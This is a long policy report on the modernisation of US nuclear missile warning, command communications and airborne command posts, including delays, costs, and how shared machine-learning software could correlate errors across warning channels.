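The first geosynchronous satellite has been delayed repeatedly. Breaking Defense's *First Next-Gen OPIR missile warning launch pushed to 2026* (2025) reported that its launch had moved from late 2025 to March 2026 at the earliest, because of development problems and a queue for rockets. GAO found that the sensor supplier had overrun its costs by about $340 million, mainly because of complex software and engineering problems, and had its testers working around the clock. The satellite was completed in January 2026, four months late.

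The satellite was due to launch in May on a Vulcan rocket, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Space Force Switches From ULA to SpaceX Rocket for Upcoming GPS Launch*. Dinner (2026), in *US Space Force pauses national security launches on ULA Vulcan rocket*, reported that a Vulcan booster malfunctioned in February for the second time in four flights, and that the Space Force then stopped using the rocket for military launches. In October the Space Force moved a next-generation warning satellite to SpaceX's Falcon Heavy, according to The Vanguard USA's *Space Force moves six NSSL launches from Vulcan to SpaceX* (2026). By then, the programme office had told GAO to expect a launch no earlier than the last quarter of 2026. Raytheon has delivered the sensors for both satellites, so the second satellite's sensor should not delay it, but GAO found no spare time in either satellite's schedule.

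The polar satellites are closer to plan. GAO reported that their launches, planned for September 2028 and September 2030, were still on schedule, although the programme has moved its date for initial capability to 2030 to allow 18 months after the first launch.

All four satellites depend on new ground software called FORGE, which will control them and process what they detect. Because early attempts went badly, the Space Force broke the project into smaller pieces in 2023, which seems to have helped. DefenseScoop (2025) reported that the first main component arrived in 2024 and that yearly updates would follow. *Space Force operationally accepts SciTec Forge missile warning ground system* (Oxford, 2025) reported that a warning squadron in Colorado accepted the second delivery for operations in September 2025. Officials expected the part that commands the satellites to be fully working in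 2028, according to Breaking Defense's *Space Force FORGEing ahead with missile warning ground system* (2025), so the first new satellite will probably start work with an unfinished ground system.

BAE Systems holds a $151 million contract for the next phase of FORGE's command software. The Space Force has a poor record with such software. In April 2026 it cancelled a $6.27 billion ground system for GPS satellites after years of delay (Chomsky, *U.S. Space Force cancels $6.27 billion GPS ground system program after delays*).

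### Hundreds of satellites in lower orbits

The few large satellites in high orbit are easy targets, and they may also fail to track hypersonic missiles, which glide and turn inside the atmosphere and are much dimmer than a rocket plume. The Pentagon therefore plans to add large numbers of cheaper satellites closer to Earth, so that losing one matters less. Frank Calvelli, then the Air Force's head of space buying, described Next-Gen OPIR in 2024 as a "bridge" to that arrangement.

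The Space Development Agency, part of the Space Force, is building the low-orbit layer. GAO's *Missile Warning Satellites* (2026) puts its cost at nearly $35 billion through 2029, including the relay satellites that carry its data. A satellite in low orbit can watch a given spot for only about ten minutes, so many satellites have to pass a track from one to the next. Each lasts about five years, so the agency will have to keep replacing them. The 72 tracking satellites it ordered in December 2025 cost about $3.5 billion, or nearly $50 million each. GAO found that the Pentagon has no reliable estimate of the system's lifetime cost.

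| Programme | Satellites | Earlier date for first launch | Latest date | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next-Gen OPIR, geosynchronous | 2 | Late 2025 | Last quarter of 2026 at the earliest | $6.0bn |
| Next-Gen OPIR, polar | 2 | September 2028 | September 2028 | $4.1bn |
| Medium orbit, first batch | 12 | September 2026 | May 2027 | $2.8bn |
| Low orbit, first operational batch | 28 | April 2025 | Not launched by 10 October 2026 | $2.8bn |

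The polar figure is the sum of two contract phases. The other three costs are calculated from GAO's annual assessment, which gives each programme's software spending and what share of the total that is.

The low-orbit batch is the furthest behind. The agency had launched 84 satellites of this generation by 10 October 2026, all of them data relays, according to The Vanguard USA's *SpaceX launches 21 SDA Tranche 1 data relay satellites* (2026). ExecutiveGov's *SDA Launches Fourth Tranche 1 Plane With Northrop Satellites* gives 2027 as the start of initial operations, including missile warning.

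GAO's more serious concern is how little the agency has demonstrated. Its eight trial tracking satellites began launching in 2023. An operator had to command a satellite to start recording, each recording lasted ten minutes, and the data took days to reach the ground. A warning satellite has to detect a launch without an operator's command and report it almost at once. The first trial satellite did not receive the software for processing images on board until March 2025, after nearly two years in orbit. The satellites did track a short-range ballistic missile through its whole flight.

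The agency nevertheless ordered the next two generations before the first operational satellites had flown. It rated the second generation as more technically mature than the first, although the second's design was less advanced. Raytheon asked to end its contract for seven satellites after concluding that it had underestimated the software. The ground contractor first estimated that adapting existing software would cost $743,000, then raised the estimate to $6.8 million.

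GAO also interviewed three military commands, including STRATCOM. Officials there could not tell how the agency chose what each generation would do, and worried that the satellites would not provide the data or coverage they need. Via Satellite's *GAO Warns of Tech Readiness, Cost and Schedule Risks for SDA Constellation* (2026) reports that the agency disagreed with the specifics of many of GAO's assertions but would work through the recommendations. The Pentagon accepted five of the six recommendations and partly accepted the other. The agency can fairly say it builds satellites faster than SBIRS satellites were built. But its case for ordering a new generation every two years depends on learning from each one. It did not expect the first operational demonstration until January 2027, 13 months after the contracts for the third generation.

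A separate Space Force programme plans to put 24 to 36 satellites in medium orbit. Late circuit boards and shortages of other parts delayed its first launch by eight months. It too ordered a second batch, in May 2025, two years before the first is due to launch.

### The radars

The Space Force periodically upgrades its early-warning radars instead of replacing them. The main ones are the large fixed PAVE PAWS arrays, PARCS in North Dakota and COBRA DANE in the Aleutian Islands. They steer their beams electronically and can follow many objects at once. GAO's annual assessment has entries for all the new satellite programmes but none for these radars, so the public has no comparable record of their cost or delays. The radars matter as much as the satellites for confirming an attack because, unlike the satellites, they do not depend on infrared.

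### What warning shares with Golden Dome

Golden Dome, the Trump administration's plan to defend the whole country against missiles, partly with interceptors in space, needs many of the sensors used for missile warning. The radars already serve both warning and defence. The low-orbit layer will carry wide-view infrared sensors to search for launches and narrower-view ones to track a missile accurately enough to aim an interceptor. Space Systems Command, the Space Force's buying arm, has ordered launches for 18 of the tracking satellites, together with a launch for eight satellites that will demonstrate missile defence.

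Sharing systems with missile defence saves money and lets missile warning draw on missile-defence funds, though that funding may not be steady. For 2026 the Pentagon requested $3.5 billion in regular funds for missile warning and tracking from space, and counted on another $9.4 billion from the 2025 reconciliation act. The reconciliation money is a one-off sum, which makes it poorly suited to funding satellites that wear out in five years.

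Missile defence and nuclear warning also have different needs. An interceptor crew needs a precise track within seconds and can tolerate some wasted shots, while a president needs to know whether an attack is real. Shared sensors also create a risk in wartime. An enemy that attacked them only to get past missile defences would also damage nuclear warning, and US officials have called attacks on NC3 highly escalatory.

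Golden Dome also includes satellites for tracking aircraft, and the Space Force gave SpaceX a $4.16 billion contract for them in May 2026. The Vanguard USA's *Space Force's first SB-AMTI launch* (2026) quotes the head of the Space Force as saying that pairing these satellites with radar aircraft would be "almost like dual phenomenology". The comparison is loose, because two radars on different platforms would still rely on the same physics. The pair would meet the standard for nuclear warning only if the satellites used another kind of sensor.

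### What machine learning could do

The most obvious use of AI is detecting faint launches. A low-orbit satellite moves at about seven kilometres a second, so the clouds, sunlit sea and warm ground behind a missile change from one image to the next. Software has to remove that background and decide whether anything left is a missile. Engineers can write the filter as fixed equations or fit it to many examples of background. With either method, lowering the detection threshold to catch dimmer missiles lets more false detections through. Defence officials told GAO that picking out targets in heavy clutter was the most uncertain part of the low-orbit system.

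Machine learning could also help classify what the sensors detect. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, describes comparing the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles. In 2024 Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the Space Force to reduce false missile tracks by estimating whether an object was likely to be a missile from its speed, shape and altitude.

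The low-orbit layer will also need to fuse tracks from different satellites. One satellite measures only direction, so two must observe the same missile from different angles to locate it in three dimensions. Geometry is enough to do this for a single missile, but when hundreds are in flight, the software must first work out which tracks belong to the same missile. A wrong match can make it report a missile that does not exist or lose track of a real one. The ground contractor is developing an application to fuse the tracks. In September 2026, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced plans for technology that would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence data and find connections that analysts might miss.

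Agahi also suggests using AI to spot faulty sensors from unusual patterns in their readings. Such software might have caught the 1980 false alarm, but the simpler message checks that engineers added afterwards would have caught it too.

Public accounts describe these tools as planned or in development. Agahi describes the existing warning systems as semi-automated, with people interpreting the results. These accounts quote no official statement that a machine-learning model contributes to the confidence level officers report. This is only weak evidence that none does, because much of the system is classified.

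### Testing without an attack

Nobody has ever launched a nuclear missile attack on the United States, so there are no recordings of one. Developers can train a model on recordings of test launches, space launches and missiles fired in regional wars, and on simulations. The recordings show what a single rocket looks like, but they contain nothing resembling hundreds of missiles rising together from Russian silos and submarines, with decoys, jamming and attacks on the satellites. An enemy might also choose a form of attack that the model had not been trained on.

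False alarms are easier to study because ambiguous events happen often, but showing that the error rate is low still takes a lot of data. If a system makes no mistakes in a number of independent trials, testers can be 95% confident that its true error rate is below about three divided by that number. Showing that it errs less than once in 1,000 events therefore takes about 3,000 events without a mistake. Developers could plausibly collect that many non-attacks, but they can only simulate attacks, which tests whether the software recognises the kinds of attack the simulation's designers imagined.

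### When two channels share an error

Suppose that in a hypothetical system, 1,000 ambiguous events a year reach both the infrared and radar channels, and each channel wrongly reports an attack in 1 event out of 1,000. Each channel then gives one false alarm a year. If their errors are independent, the chance that both are wrong about a given event is one in a million, so both report the same false attack about once in a thousand years.

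If the two channels share some software and one error in ten is common to both, the shared errors alone occur in 1 event out of 10,000, or about 0.1 times a year. False agreement rises a hundredfold, from once in a thousand years to once in ten, although each channel is as accurate as before. In general, if each channel errs with probability *p* and a share *s* of the errors is common, the chance of false agreement per event is *sp* + (1 − *s*)²*p*². When *p* is small, the first term is much larger than the second, even for a small *s*.

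The change also affects how much an officer should trust a warning that both channels give. The last column below assumes, again only for illustration, that a real attack happens once a century and that both channels always detect it.

| Errors per channel | Share of errors in common | False agreements a year | Chance that an agreed warning is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | None | 0.001 | 91% |
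| 1 in 1,000 | One in ten | 0.1 | 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | None | 0.00001 | 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | One in ten | 0.01 | 50% |

The lower two rows represent the case for AI. Agahi argues that AI could help operators rule out false alarms and focus on credible threats, and that people may be unable to process the growing volume of sensor data quickly enough in a crisis. If learning software cut each channel's errors tenfold and the channels stayed independent, false agreement would become a hundred times rarer. If the software also made one in ten of the remaining errors common to both channels, false agreement would be ten times more frequent than with the original independent channels. It would be about as frequent as it was originally if about 1% of the remaining errors were shared.

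That comparison is unfair to AI in one respect, because it assumes that today's channels are fully independent. The alarms of 1979 and 1980 came from equipment that both channels shared, and digital networks have probably not removed all such links. If one error in ten already affects both channels, software that made each channel ten times more accurate without raising that share would also make false agreement ten times rarer. The dispute therefore depends on how much new software would raise the share, which engineers could measure by running both channels on the same recorded events and comparing their mistakes. The results would probably be classified.

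Two companies that train on the same simulated attacks may build the same wrong assumption into their products. In the low-orbit layer, GAO found that several satellite contractors use the same provider for their infrared sensor and its clutter-removal algorithm. Sharing a provider helps carry lessons from the trial satellites over to later ones. It does not by itself weaken dual phenomenology, because the radars remain separate. But an officer who treated agreement between satellites from two of these contractors as independent confirmation would be overconfident.

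Two accurate channels could also agree on a real launch and still mislead an officer about what it means. Agahi points out that deciding whether a launch is a threat requires political and military context that an AI system may lack. Petrov's argument about the five missiles relied on such context rather than on any sensor.

Given the arithmetic, the simplest protection is to keep learned software out of one channel, or to build each channel's software from separate code and training data. Golden Dome probably creates pressure against this separation, because interceptors need a single fused track as quickly as possible, and the easiest way to produce one is to run every sensor's data through the same software.

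## Replacing the communications links to nuclear forces

An emergency action message has to reach missile crews underground, submarines at sea and bombers in the air, possibly during a nuclear attack. The Pentagon is buying new satellites, terminals, radios and computers, and some of these projects are years late.

### Why the order goes out by many routes

The officers who send the order cannot know which links still work after an attack. Trying one link and waiting for confirmation would take longer than the launch timetable allows, and a submerged submarine normally would not reply, because a radio transmission can give away its position. The command centre therefore sends the same message over every link at once, since receiving it twice does a crew no harm.

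The message is short enough for even the slowest link to carry in full. At eight bits a character, its 150 characters come to 1,200 bits, which a 100-bit-per-second radio link could send in 12 seconds.

| Route | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Landlines | High capacity, and radio jamming has no effect on them | An enemy can destroy cables and switching sites, and cables cannot reach aircraft or submarines at sea |
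| Protected satellites | Wide coverage, with narrow beams that are hard to jam | There are few satellites, and Russia and China are developing weapons against them |
| High-frequency radio | Reaches aircraft thousands of kilometres away without a satellite | Nuclear explosions at high altitude can disrupt it for hours |
| Very-low-frequency radio | Travels very far and penetrates some way into seawater | Very low capacity, and it needs enormous antennas, so there are few fixed stations |

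The radio routes differ mostly because of the ionosphere, the electrically charged layer of the upper atmosphere. High-frequency signals travel beyond the horizon by bouncing off it. A nuclear explosion high above the Earth adds electric charge to the lower part of this layer, which then absorbs the signals. Satellite links at extremely high frequencies pass through the layer and recover sooner. Very-low-frequency waves, which are 10 to 100 kilometres long, travel between the ground and the bottom of the ionosphere, and the disturbance affects them less. The Navy's relay aircraft carry very-low-frequency transmitters in case the ground stations are lost.

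Each extra communications route is also another way for a false message to reach crews. Crews check the codes in messages that arrive by any route, so an intruder who got into a communications line would still need the codes.

GAO reviewed groups of NC3 programmes in 2015 and 2017. Undated summaries of both reviews are still online and are easy to mistake for current findings. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the 2015 review found that the Pentagon had delayed new satellite terminals for its bombers by several years, and the 2017 review found that four of the six largest Air Force programmes had schedules so tight that any problem in development could delay them. Some of that work is now complete. In April 2026 General Stephen Davis, who commands the Air Force's bombers and land-based missiles, told senators that the Air Force had finished installing upgraded emergency-message terminals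 for its missile crews. The bomber terminals are still not in production.

### AEHF satellites and Evolved Strategic Satcom

The main protected satellites for nuclear forces are the six Advanced Extremely High Frequency (AEHF) satellites, which each weigh more than six tons and work alongside five older Milstar satellites. They also serve conventional forces. Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman won a $2.7 billion development contract in November 2001, according to Forecast International's *$2.8B Space Force Deal Kicks Off $12B ESS Program with Boeing* (2025), and the first satellite launched in August 2010.

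Milstar's original service ran at no more than 2,400 bits a second, while AEHF can carry about eight million. The Pentagon moved its nuclear communications almost entirely to the faster service in 2025, according to Defense Daily's *Space Force Holding Reverse Industry Day For Evolved Strategic SATCOM*. The extra capacity makes little difference to the launch order, which even the old service could send in half a second, but it matters for conferences between the president and commanders, new targeting data, and reports from the forces on their condition.

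Evolved Strategic Satcom (ESS) will replace AEHF. The Space Force paid three companies to develop competing designs from 2020, and in July 2025 it chose Boeing to build the first two satellites for $2.8 billion, with an option for two more. It expects the satellites to cost about $12 billion in all, excluding the ground system, encryption equipment and terminals. Lifeboat Foundation's *Space Force opens bidding for classified communications satellites* (2024), a repost of a trade newsletter, put the procurement at $8 billion. The two figures may not cover the same number of satellites, so the difference is not good evidence of an overrun. The Space Force has not decided how many it will buy, but says there will be more than six.

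The contract for the first four satellites reimburses Boeing's costs, so the government bears most of the risk of cost overruns. Later satellites may have a fixed price, but the Space Force may also buy them from Boeing without a new competition.

ESS has no clear delay so far. The Space Force has aimed to deploy it in budget year 2030, which ends in September 2030, and to have an initial capability in budget year 2032. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported in July 2025 that Boeing expected to deliver the first two satellites by 2031. These could be loose descriptions of the same schedule, or the first satellites could already be a few months behind the Space Force's target.

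When Space Systems Command awarded the contract, it said ESS would arrive "in a fraction of the cost and time of legacy programs". Whether ESS is faster than AEHF depends on where the count starts. AEHF took nearly nine years from its development contract to its first launch. ESS would take about six years from the Boeing contract to delivery, but about eleven from the start of the design competition. The cost claim is harder to support, because AEHF's $2.7 billion covered only development. GAO's 2026 assessment of weapon programmes has no separate entry for ESS, so the Space Force's own figures are the main public evidence.

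Satellites in geosynchronous orbit sit above the equator, so they cover the far north poorly. ESS will include polar versions. Until they arrive, the Space Force is using two American communications payloads on Norwegian satellites as a stopgap. Smith (2026), in *Space Force Extends Arctic Comms Capability With EPS-R Operational Milestone*, reports that the payloads, launched in 2024, entered operational service in March 2026. They should last into the mid-2030s.

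The satellites also need software to plan their use. In 2026 the Space Force gave Sphinx Defense $287 million to finish a prototype, according to Defense Daily's *Space Force Awards ESS Mission Planning App To Sphinx Defense*.

### The FAB-T terminals and the bombers

A protected satellite is useful only to people with a compatible terminal. The Space Force buys the satellites and the separate services buy the terminals, and in the past the two have not arrived together. GAO's *DOD Satellite Communications* (2025) gives the example of a military mobile-phone system whose first satellite was launched in 2012. Twelve years later, the Pentagon was still not using all the system's capabilities because the terminals were late.

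The Family of Advanced Beyond Line-of-Sight Terminals (FAB-T) is the main terminal programme for nuclear command. Its terminals have to withstand the electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear explosion and work with Milstar, AEHF and ESS satellites. The Air Force gave Boeing the contract in 2002 but grew dissatisfied with its performance. It reopened the competition and chose Raytheon in June 2014, when AEHF satellites had been in orbit for almost four years.

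The version for command posts consists of 84 terminals, including those on the E-4B and E-6B aircraft. The commander of STRATCOM told Congress in February 2024 that the terminals were close to fully fielded.

The bomber version is much further behind. The Air Force planned to begin producing terminals for the B-52 between January and March 2026. Defense Daily reports that the Air Force has put off the production decision because the dish antennas might affect how the aircraft flies, a problem engineers have yet to solve. The Air Force had also planned to put the terminals on its RC-135 reconnaissance aircraft, but STRATCOM dropped that plan in favour of other links. GAO's 2026 assessment has no separate entry for FAB-T, so its present cost is hard to establish.

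Davis (2026), in *FY27 Posture for Department of War Nuclear Forces*, gave senators a more optimistic account, telling them that the Air Force was "fielding advanced beyond-line-of-sight communications" for the B-52. This is hard to reconcile with the Defense Daily report, which says that the decision needed before regular production can start has not been made, and gives the technical reason. Davis was probably describing a programme under way, not terminals in use across the fleet.

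The delay leaves the B-52 without a link that should hold up well after a nuclear explosion, though bombers have other radio links. The B-2 is closer to an upgrade. Davis said its new communications equipment had finished testing and the Air Force was speeding up installation in 2026.

### The computer with the floppy disks

The Strategic Automated Command and Control System (SACCS) carries emergency messages over a ground network to the missile forces and other units. It became fully operational in January 1968, according to Task & Purpose's *US nuclear forces have quietly kissed their floppy disks goodbye*. In 2016, GAO described the system's old IBM computer and floppy disks. Smithsonian magazine's *The U.S. Nuclear Program Still Uses Eight-Inch Floppy Disks* puts each disk's capacity at 80 kilobytes.

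The Pentagon told GAO that it would update the system's storage, terminals and some processors by the end of fiscal year 2017, in September. The Air Force replaced the disks with solid-state storage in June 2019, about 21 months late. Public accounts of the change do not explain the delay.

When the Air Force replaced the floppy disks in SACCS, it changed only the storage, though news reports in October 2019 treated this as the end of the old system. PC Gamer's *The US Air Force has finally stopped using floppy disks* reported that the IBM computers would probably stay for some time. Very little is public about what has happened since. HigherGov, a website that tracks federal contracts, lists a support contract for the missile force that includes work on "saccs-r", which probably stands for a SACCS replacement. The listing gives no cost, schedule or status for that work. The public evidence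 does not show that a successor to the whole system has entered service.

Davis described a new planning and command program, the Strategic Mission Planning and Execution System, which will combine several older planning systems into one shared tool. It might take over some of the work that people now do on older computers, but Davis did not present it as a successor to SACCS.

### Digital high-frequency radio

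The ionosphere changes through the day, so operators of older high-frequency radios have to keep finding frequencies that work. A digital radio can test many frequencies automatically, switch when one fades, and add extra bits that let the receiver repair errors. It can find a working frequency sooner than an operator using older equipment, but it cannot get a signal through when the ionosphere is absorbing every frequency it can use.

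The Air Force is considering digital high-frequency radio for the Sentinel missile. Defense Daily's *Air Force Explores Digital HF For Sentinel* reports that the service may add it between 2031 and 2033, depending on how the technology develops, and plans to field the missile in 2033. The work is still exploratory, so it has no firm programme cost and no original date against which to measure a delay.

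Davis also told senators that the Air Force was developing a "non-space-based digital communications network", but did not say which technology it uses. Digital high-frequency radio would fit the description. The network is evidently meant to give crews a modern link if an enemy disabled the satellites.

The Air Force is also installing a new very-low-frequency receiver for its missile crews, with support for newer encryption standards. GAO's 2015 and 2017 reviews covered a very-low-frequency receiver programme, so this work has lasted more than a decade, although the present receiver may be a later version.

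### What digital equipment gains and what it risks

Spare parts, which were already hard to find in 2016, are the least disputed reason to replace the old equipment.

Encryption is another reason to replace the links. Old hardware can become less secure without being altered, because it may be unable to run the stronger codes that the National Security Agency now expects. This is partly why the very-low-frequency receivers have to change.

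The launch order already reaches crews in seconds, so speed is a weaker reason to send it over digital links. These links save time at other steps, such as assembling a conference, sending a bomber a new target or finding out which units are ready. They could also remove the need to copy data by hand from one screen to another.

The argument for keeping old, isolated equipment is that there are few ways to reach it. Lieutenant Colonel Jason Rossi, whose squadron ran SACCS in 2019, told reporters, "You can't hack something that doesn't have an IP address", the number that identifies a device on an internet-style network. An attacker would probably need physical access or an insider, which is far harder to arrange than a remote connection. Technicians could still introduce a problem, deliberately or by accident, when they load data, install parts or repair faults, so the Washington Times (2019)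 overstated the system's security when it described it as considered unhackable.

The design work for ESS involves the same trade-off on a smaller scale. Companies used to exchange classified engineering files on discs sent by courier or secure mail, which was slow but did not connect their networks. MeriTalk's *SSC's Project Enigma Replaces 'Sneakernet' for Classified Collaboration* describes a secure network, used by six companies, that has cut those transfers from weeks to minutes. The network's manager said that one of the biggest technical problems was that each company's systems arrived with unknown settings and security, which engineers had to examine before connecting them.

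STRATCOM is also modernising its own network. GDIT (2025), a computing subsidiary of General Dynamics, won a contract worth up to $1.5 billion over seven years to do this and says the work includes critical nuclear command systems. GovCon Wire reports that the company will move the command to a mixture of its own computers and cloud services, and add AI to its data systems. It will also introduce "zero trust" security, which checks every user and device each time, even those already inside the network. Davis said the Air Force uses machine learning to watch for intruders. It is not public how much of the launch-order path will run on such networks.

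More links can also make a network harder to break. In older military satellite systems, each kind of terminal works with one kind of satellite through one kind of ground station, so the failure of any part stops the traffic. GAO describes a Pentagon plan for terminals that can switch between satellite systems, as a mobile phone roams between networks. The Pentagon hopes to have parts of this working by about 2030, but GAO judged that the harder work of joining the systems together still lay ahead. The plan covers military satellite communications in general, not only the nuclear links.

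As with the warning sensors, the benefit of extra routes depends on whether one fault can affect them all. In a hypothetical case, four routes each have a 30% chance of failing in an attack. If they fail independently, all four fail in 0.3⁴ of attacks, or about 0.8%. If they also share software with a 5% chance of a flaw that stops all four at once, the chance of losing every route rises to about 5.8%.

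A fifth route that runs the same software barely helps, lowering the chance that every route fails to 5.2%. If the fifth route has separate software and the same 30% chance of failing, that chance falls to 1.7%. On these numbers, an old link that fails often adds more protection than a newer one that shares the others' weakness. The Air Force could get the same protection from a modern link if it used different software and suppliers from the rest. Replacing every link within a few years with one common design would remove that protection, even if no single upgrade was a mistake.

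A cyber attack on these links is more likely to block or delay messages, or to corrupt reports about the forces, than to cause a launch, because a forged order would still need valid codes. Blocking messages would still be serious because it would directly weaken positive control. Congress requires the Pentagon to assess the cyber resilience of nuclear command every year, according to the Congressional Research Service. The US defence law for 2022 also ordered an independent review of the safety and security of nuclear weapons and NC3, including cyber risks that could lead to unauthorised or inadvertent use.

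### Links to the conventional joint network

The military also wants to connect its conventional forces more closely, so that data from any service's sensors can reach whichever commander needs it. This concept is called Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control (CJADC2). At present analysts often read information from one system and type it into another, which the Pentagon calls "swivel chair" work.

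CJADC2 and NC3 are separate efforts, but they overlap in several places. Nuclear and conventional forces share the AEHF satellites, and a budget summary on HigherGov describes ESS as the backbone of "Joint All Domain" NC3. Pentagon officials have discussed integrating the nuclear and conventional command systems. The bombers fly both nuclear and conventional missions. After B-2s struck Iranian nuclear sites with conventional bombs in June 2025, Lieutenant General Jason Armagost, a senior bomber commander, said the Air Force needed better secure links to its bombers, according to Military Times' *US Air Force eyes improved comms with bombers after Midnight Hammer* (2026).

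A shared network would let a president see the conventional war and the state of the nuclear forces together, and spare the services from paying for two sets of equipment. The main objection, which also applies to sensors shared with missile defence, is that an enemy fighting a conventional battle could damage nuclear command without meaning to. A flaw in one of the many conventional systems might also spread to a nuclear one. Major Claire Randolph, speaking at the same event as Armagost, said that a direct line from a distant headquarters to every cockpit could tempt commanders to make decisions without knowing what the crew knows. Randolph was talking about conventional missions, but a nuclear mission depends even more on everyone knowing whose orders to follow.

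GAO's *Defense Command and Control* (2025) gives reasons to doubt that the joint network, CJADC2, could soon carry anything as demanding as nuclear orders. The Pentagon began the effort in 2019 and asked for more than $1.4 billion for it in 2025. GAO's auditors, who spoke to all 11 combatant commands, including STRATCOM, found that the Pentagon still had no framework for deciding which investments belonged to CJADC2 or for measuring progress. The services were building their own systems largely in isolation. The original slogan of connecting "every sensor to every shooter" had lost support, and a senior Air Force official called the idea unrealistic.

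Excessive classification was one of the largest obstacles, because it kept commands from sharing data with each other. Officials did not know of anyone working on a solution, and CJADC2's leaders told GAO that the problem was outside their authority. The problem would probably be worse for nuclear data, which is among the most tightly held in the government. Some of that data is kept separate deliberately, and removing the separation would weaken negative control.

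GAO did not audit the nuclear links in that review, so its findings do not show that those links have similar problems. But NC3 would inherit the problems GAO found if it came to depend on the joint network. GAO recommended that the Pentagon set up a framework, share lessons from experiments, and deal with the main obstacles. The Pentagon accepted two of these recommendations and partly accepted the third, and GAO's website lists all three as open.

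## The flying command posts

Launch centres and radio stations on the ground cannot move, and an attacker knows where most of them are. An aircraft in flight is much harder to hit, so the United States keeps two types of flying command post. The Air Force's E-4B can shelter national leaders while they command. The Navy's E-6B can relay orders to submarines and launch land-based missiles if the crews on the ground cannot. Both types are old, and the plan for replacing them splits the E-6B's two jobs between different services.

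### What the aircraft do

The E-4B is a Boeing 747 fitted out as a headquarters for the president, the defence secretary and the Joint Chiefs of Staff. It carries up to 112 people and can stay in the air for days if tankers refuel it, according to Newsmax's *'Doomsday Plane' LAX Landing Sparks Anxiety Online* (2026). The Air Force has four and keeps at least one on alert at all times. It also uses them for ordinary travel. The Los Angeles landing set off online rumours of war, but the plane was taking the defence secretary to visit a rocket company.

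An airborne headquarters helps a president only if the president can reach it in time. During the false alarm of November 1979, the president's command post took off without him. On Blair's timetable, a president has to decide by minute 17, which leaves little time to board an aircraft first. The E-4B is probably most useful in a crisis that builds slowly, or after an attack, as a headquarters for whoever is then in command.

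The Navy calls its submarine relay Take Charge and Move Out, or TACAMO. The E-6B, a converted Boeing 707, sends very-low-frequency signals to submerged submarines through a wire several kilometres long that trails behind it. Its crews receive emergency action messages, check them and send them on to the submarines. The Navy has 16 of these aircraft.

The third job is nicknamed Looking Glass. The Air Force began it in 1961 and kept up a continuous alert until 1990, according to *USSTRATCOM Looking Glass team visits Keesler AFB*, an article from the military news service DVIDS. Officers on board can launch the land-based missiles by radio. The 45 launch centres on the ground control about 400 of these missiles. Because the aircraft can also launch them, an enemy trying to disable the whole missile force would have to attack the silos as well as the launch centres.

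Crews still practise launching missiles from the air. In September 2025 they used the airborne equipment over Montana to take a missile through its launch commands, stopping before the first stage ignited. That November an Air Force crew aboard a Navy E-6B launched an unarmed Minuteman III from California, according to Defense-Aerospace's *Congress Demands Answers on the Future of the Airborne Command Post* (2025).

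Air Force EC-135C aircraft flew the Looking Glass mission until 1998, when the E-6B took it over, according to Defense Daily's *USAF Seeks Comments From Companies By Jan. 8 On Looking Glass-Next*. Using one aircraft for both jobs meant the Pentagon did not need a second fleet, but a fault that grounded the E-6B could now disable both the airborne link to the submarines and the airborne launch system.

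| Replacement | Job | Aircraft planned | Budget requests | Latest public schedule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E-4C | Headquarters for national leaders | 5 | $1.8bn for 2026, $2.2bn for 2027 | Contract work ends July 2036 |
| E-130J | Relay to submarines | 31 | $1.2bn for 2026 | Production decision about a year late, no public date for entering service |
| Looking Glass-Next | Back-up launch of land-based missiles | Undecided | $65m for 2027 | Plan for buying it due by September 2026 |

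The Air Force's budget descriptions and GAO's assessment name no AI function for any of these aircraft.

### The E-4C

The E-4Bs averaged more than 51 years old in 2025, according to FlightGlobal's *Sierra Nevada begins flight testing E-4C 'Doomsday' aircraft*. The Air Force plans to replace them with the E-4C, or Survivable Airborne Operations Center. Boeing, which built the E-4B, withdrew from the competition in 2023 because it could not agree on contract terms with the Air Force. Sierra Nevada Corporation, the only remaining bidder, won a $13 billion contract in April 2024. Military Times' *Flight tests begin on US Air Force's new 'doomsday plane'* (2025) reports that the contract is for five aircraft and is the largest in the company's history. The Air Force has not confirmed how many it will field.

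Boeing delivered its last new 747 in early 2023, so Sierra Nevada agreed to buy five used 747-8 airliners from Korean Air. Four had arrived by April 2025. The company has to harden them against radiation and electromagnetic pulse, equip them to refuel in flight, and install new antennas and computers. The Air Force wants the electronics to have open interfaces so it can later replace one part without rebuilding the rest or going back to the original supplier.

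Sierra Nevada made the first test flight on 7 August 2025, long before the E-4C's design was final, to find problems and gather data for the design. The critical design review, at which the Air Force examines the detailed design, will start in budget year 2027 and last through 2029, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Starting to Ramp Up Development of New NC3 Aircraft*. Sierra Nevada is due to finish the work in July 2036, when any E-4B still flying will be about 60 years old.

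The Air Force expects to spend more than $10 billion on the E-4C over the five years from 2027, including $2.52 billion in 2028 and $2.71 billion in 2029. Adding the $1.8 billion requested for 2026 brings the total to nearly $12 billion, which is most of the contract's value, with almost five years of work still to pay for after 2031. This doesn't prove an overrun, because the programme's budget also covers work outside Sierra Nevada's contract, such as an engine overhaul by GE Aerospace, and spending may fall steeply after 2031. But GAO's 2026 assessment of weapon programmes has no separate entry for the E-4C, so there is no public audit to show whether the contract is over budget.

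### The E-130J

The Navy is moving the submarine relay to the E-130J, a version of the four-propeller C-130J-30 Hercules transport. An earlier Hercules, the EC-130Q, did the same job from 1963 to 1993. The Navy's long-term plan is for 31 E-130Js, six for development and 25 from production, according to *Hải quân Mỹ tiếp nhận máy bay C-130J đầu tiên* (2026), an article in the Hanoi newspaper An ninh Thủ đô.

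The Hercules is still in production, and it can use smaller airfields than a large jet, so the Navy could scatter its aircraft if an enemy attacked the main bases. But it is slower than the E-6B and cannot fly as high, so it would take longer to reach its station and have more trouble avoiding bad weather. Flying lower also leaves less room beneath the aircraft for its trailing radio wire, which transmits best when it hangs almost straight down.

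The Navy gave Northrop Grumman the development contract in December 2024. Like Boeing's satellite contract, it reimburses the company's costs, and it adds a fee that depends on performance. The Navy chose this arrangement because fitting the equipment into the aircraft was complex and risky. Three months before the award, an independent review had warned that the existing mission equipment would have to be made lighter to fit the Hercules. GAO found in 2026 that the contractors were reducing the weight and that the decision to begin low-rate production had slipped by about a year.

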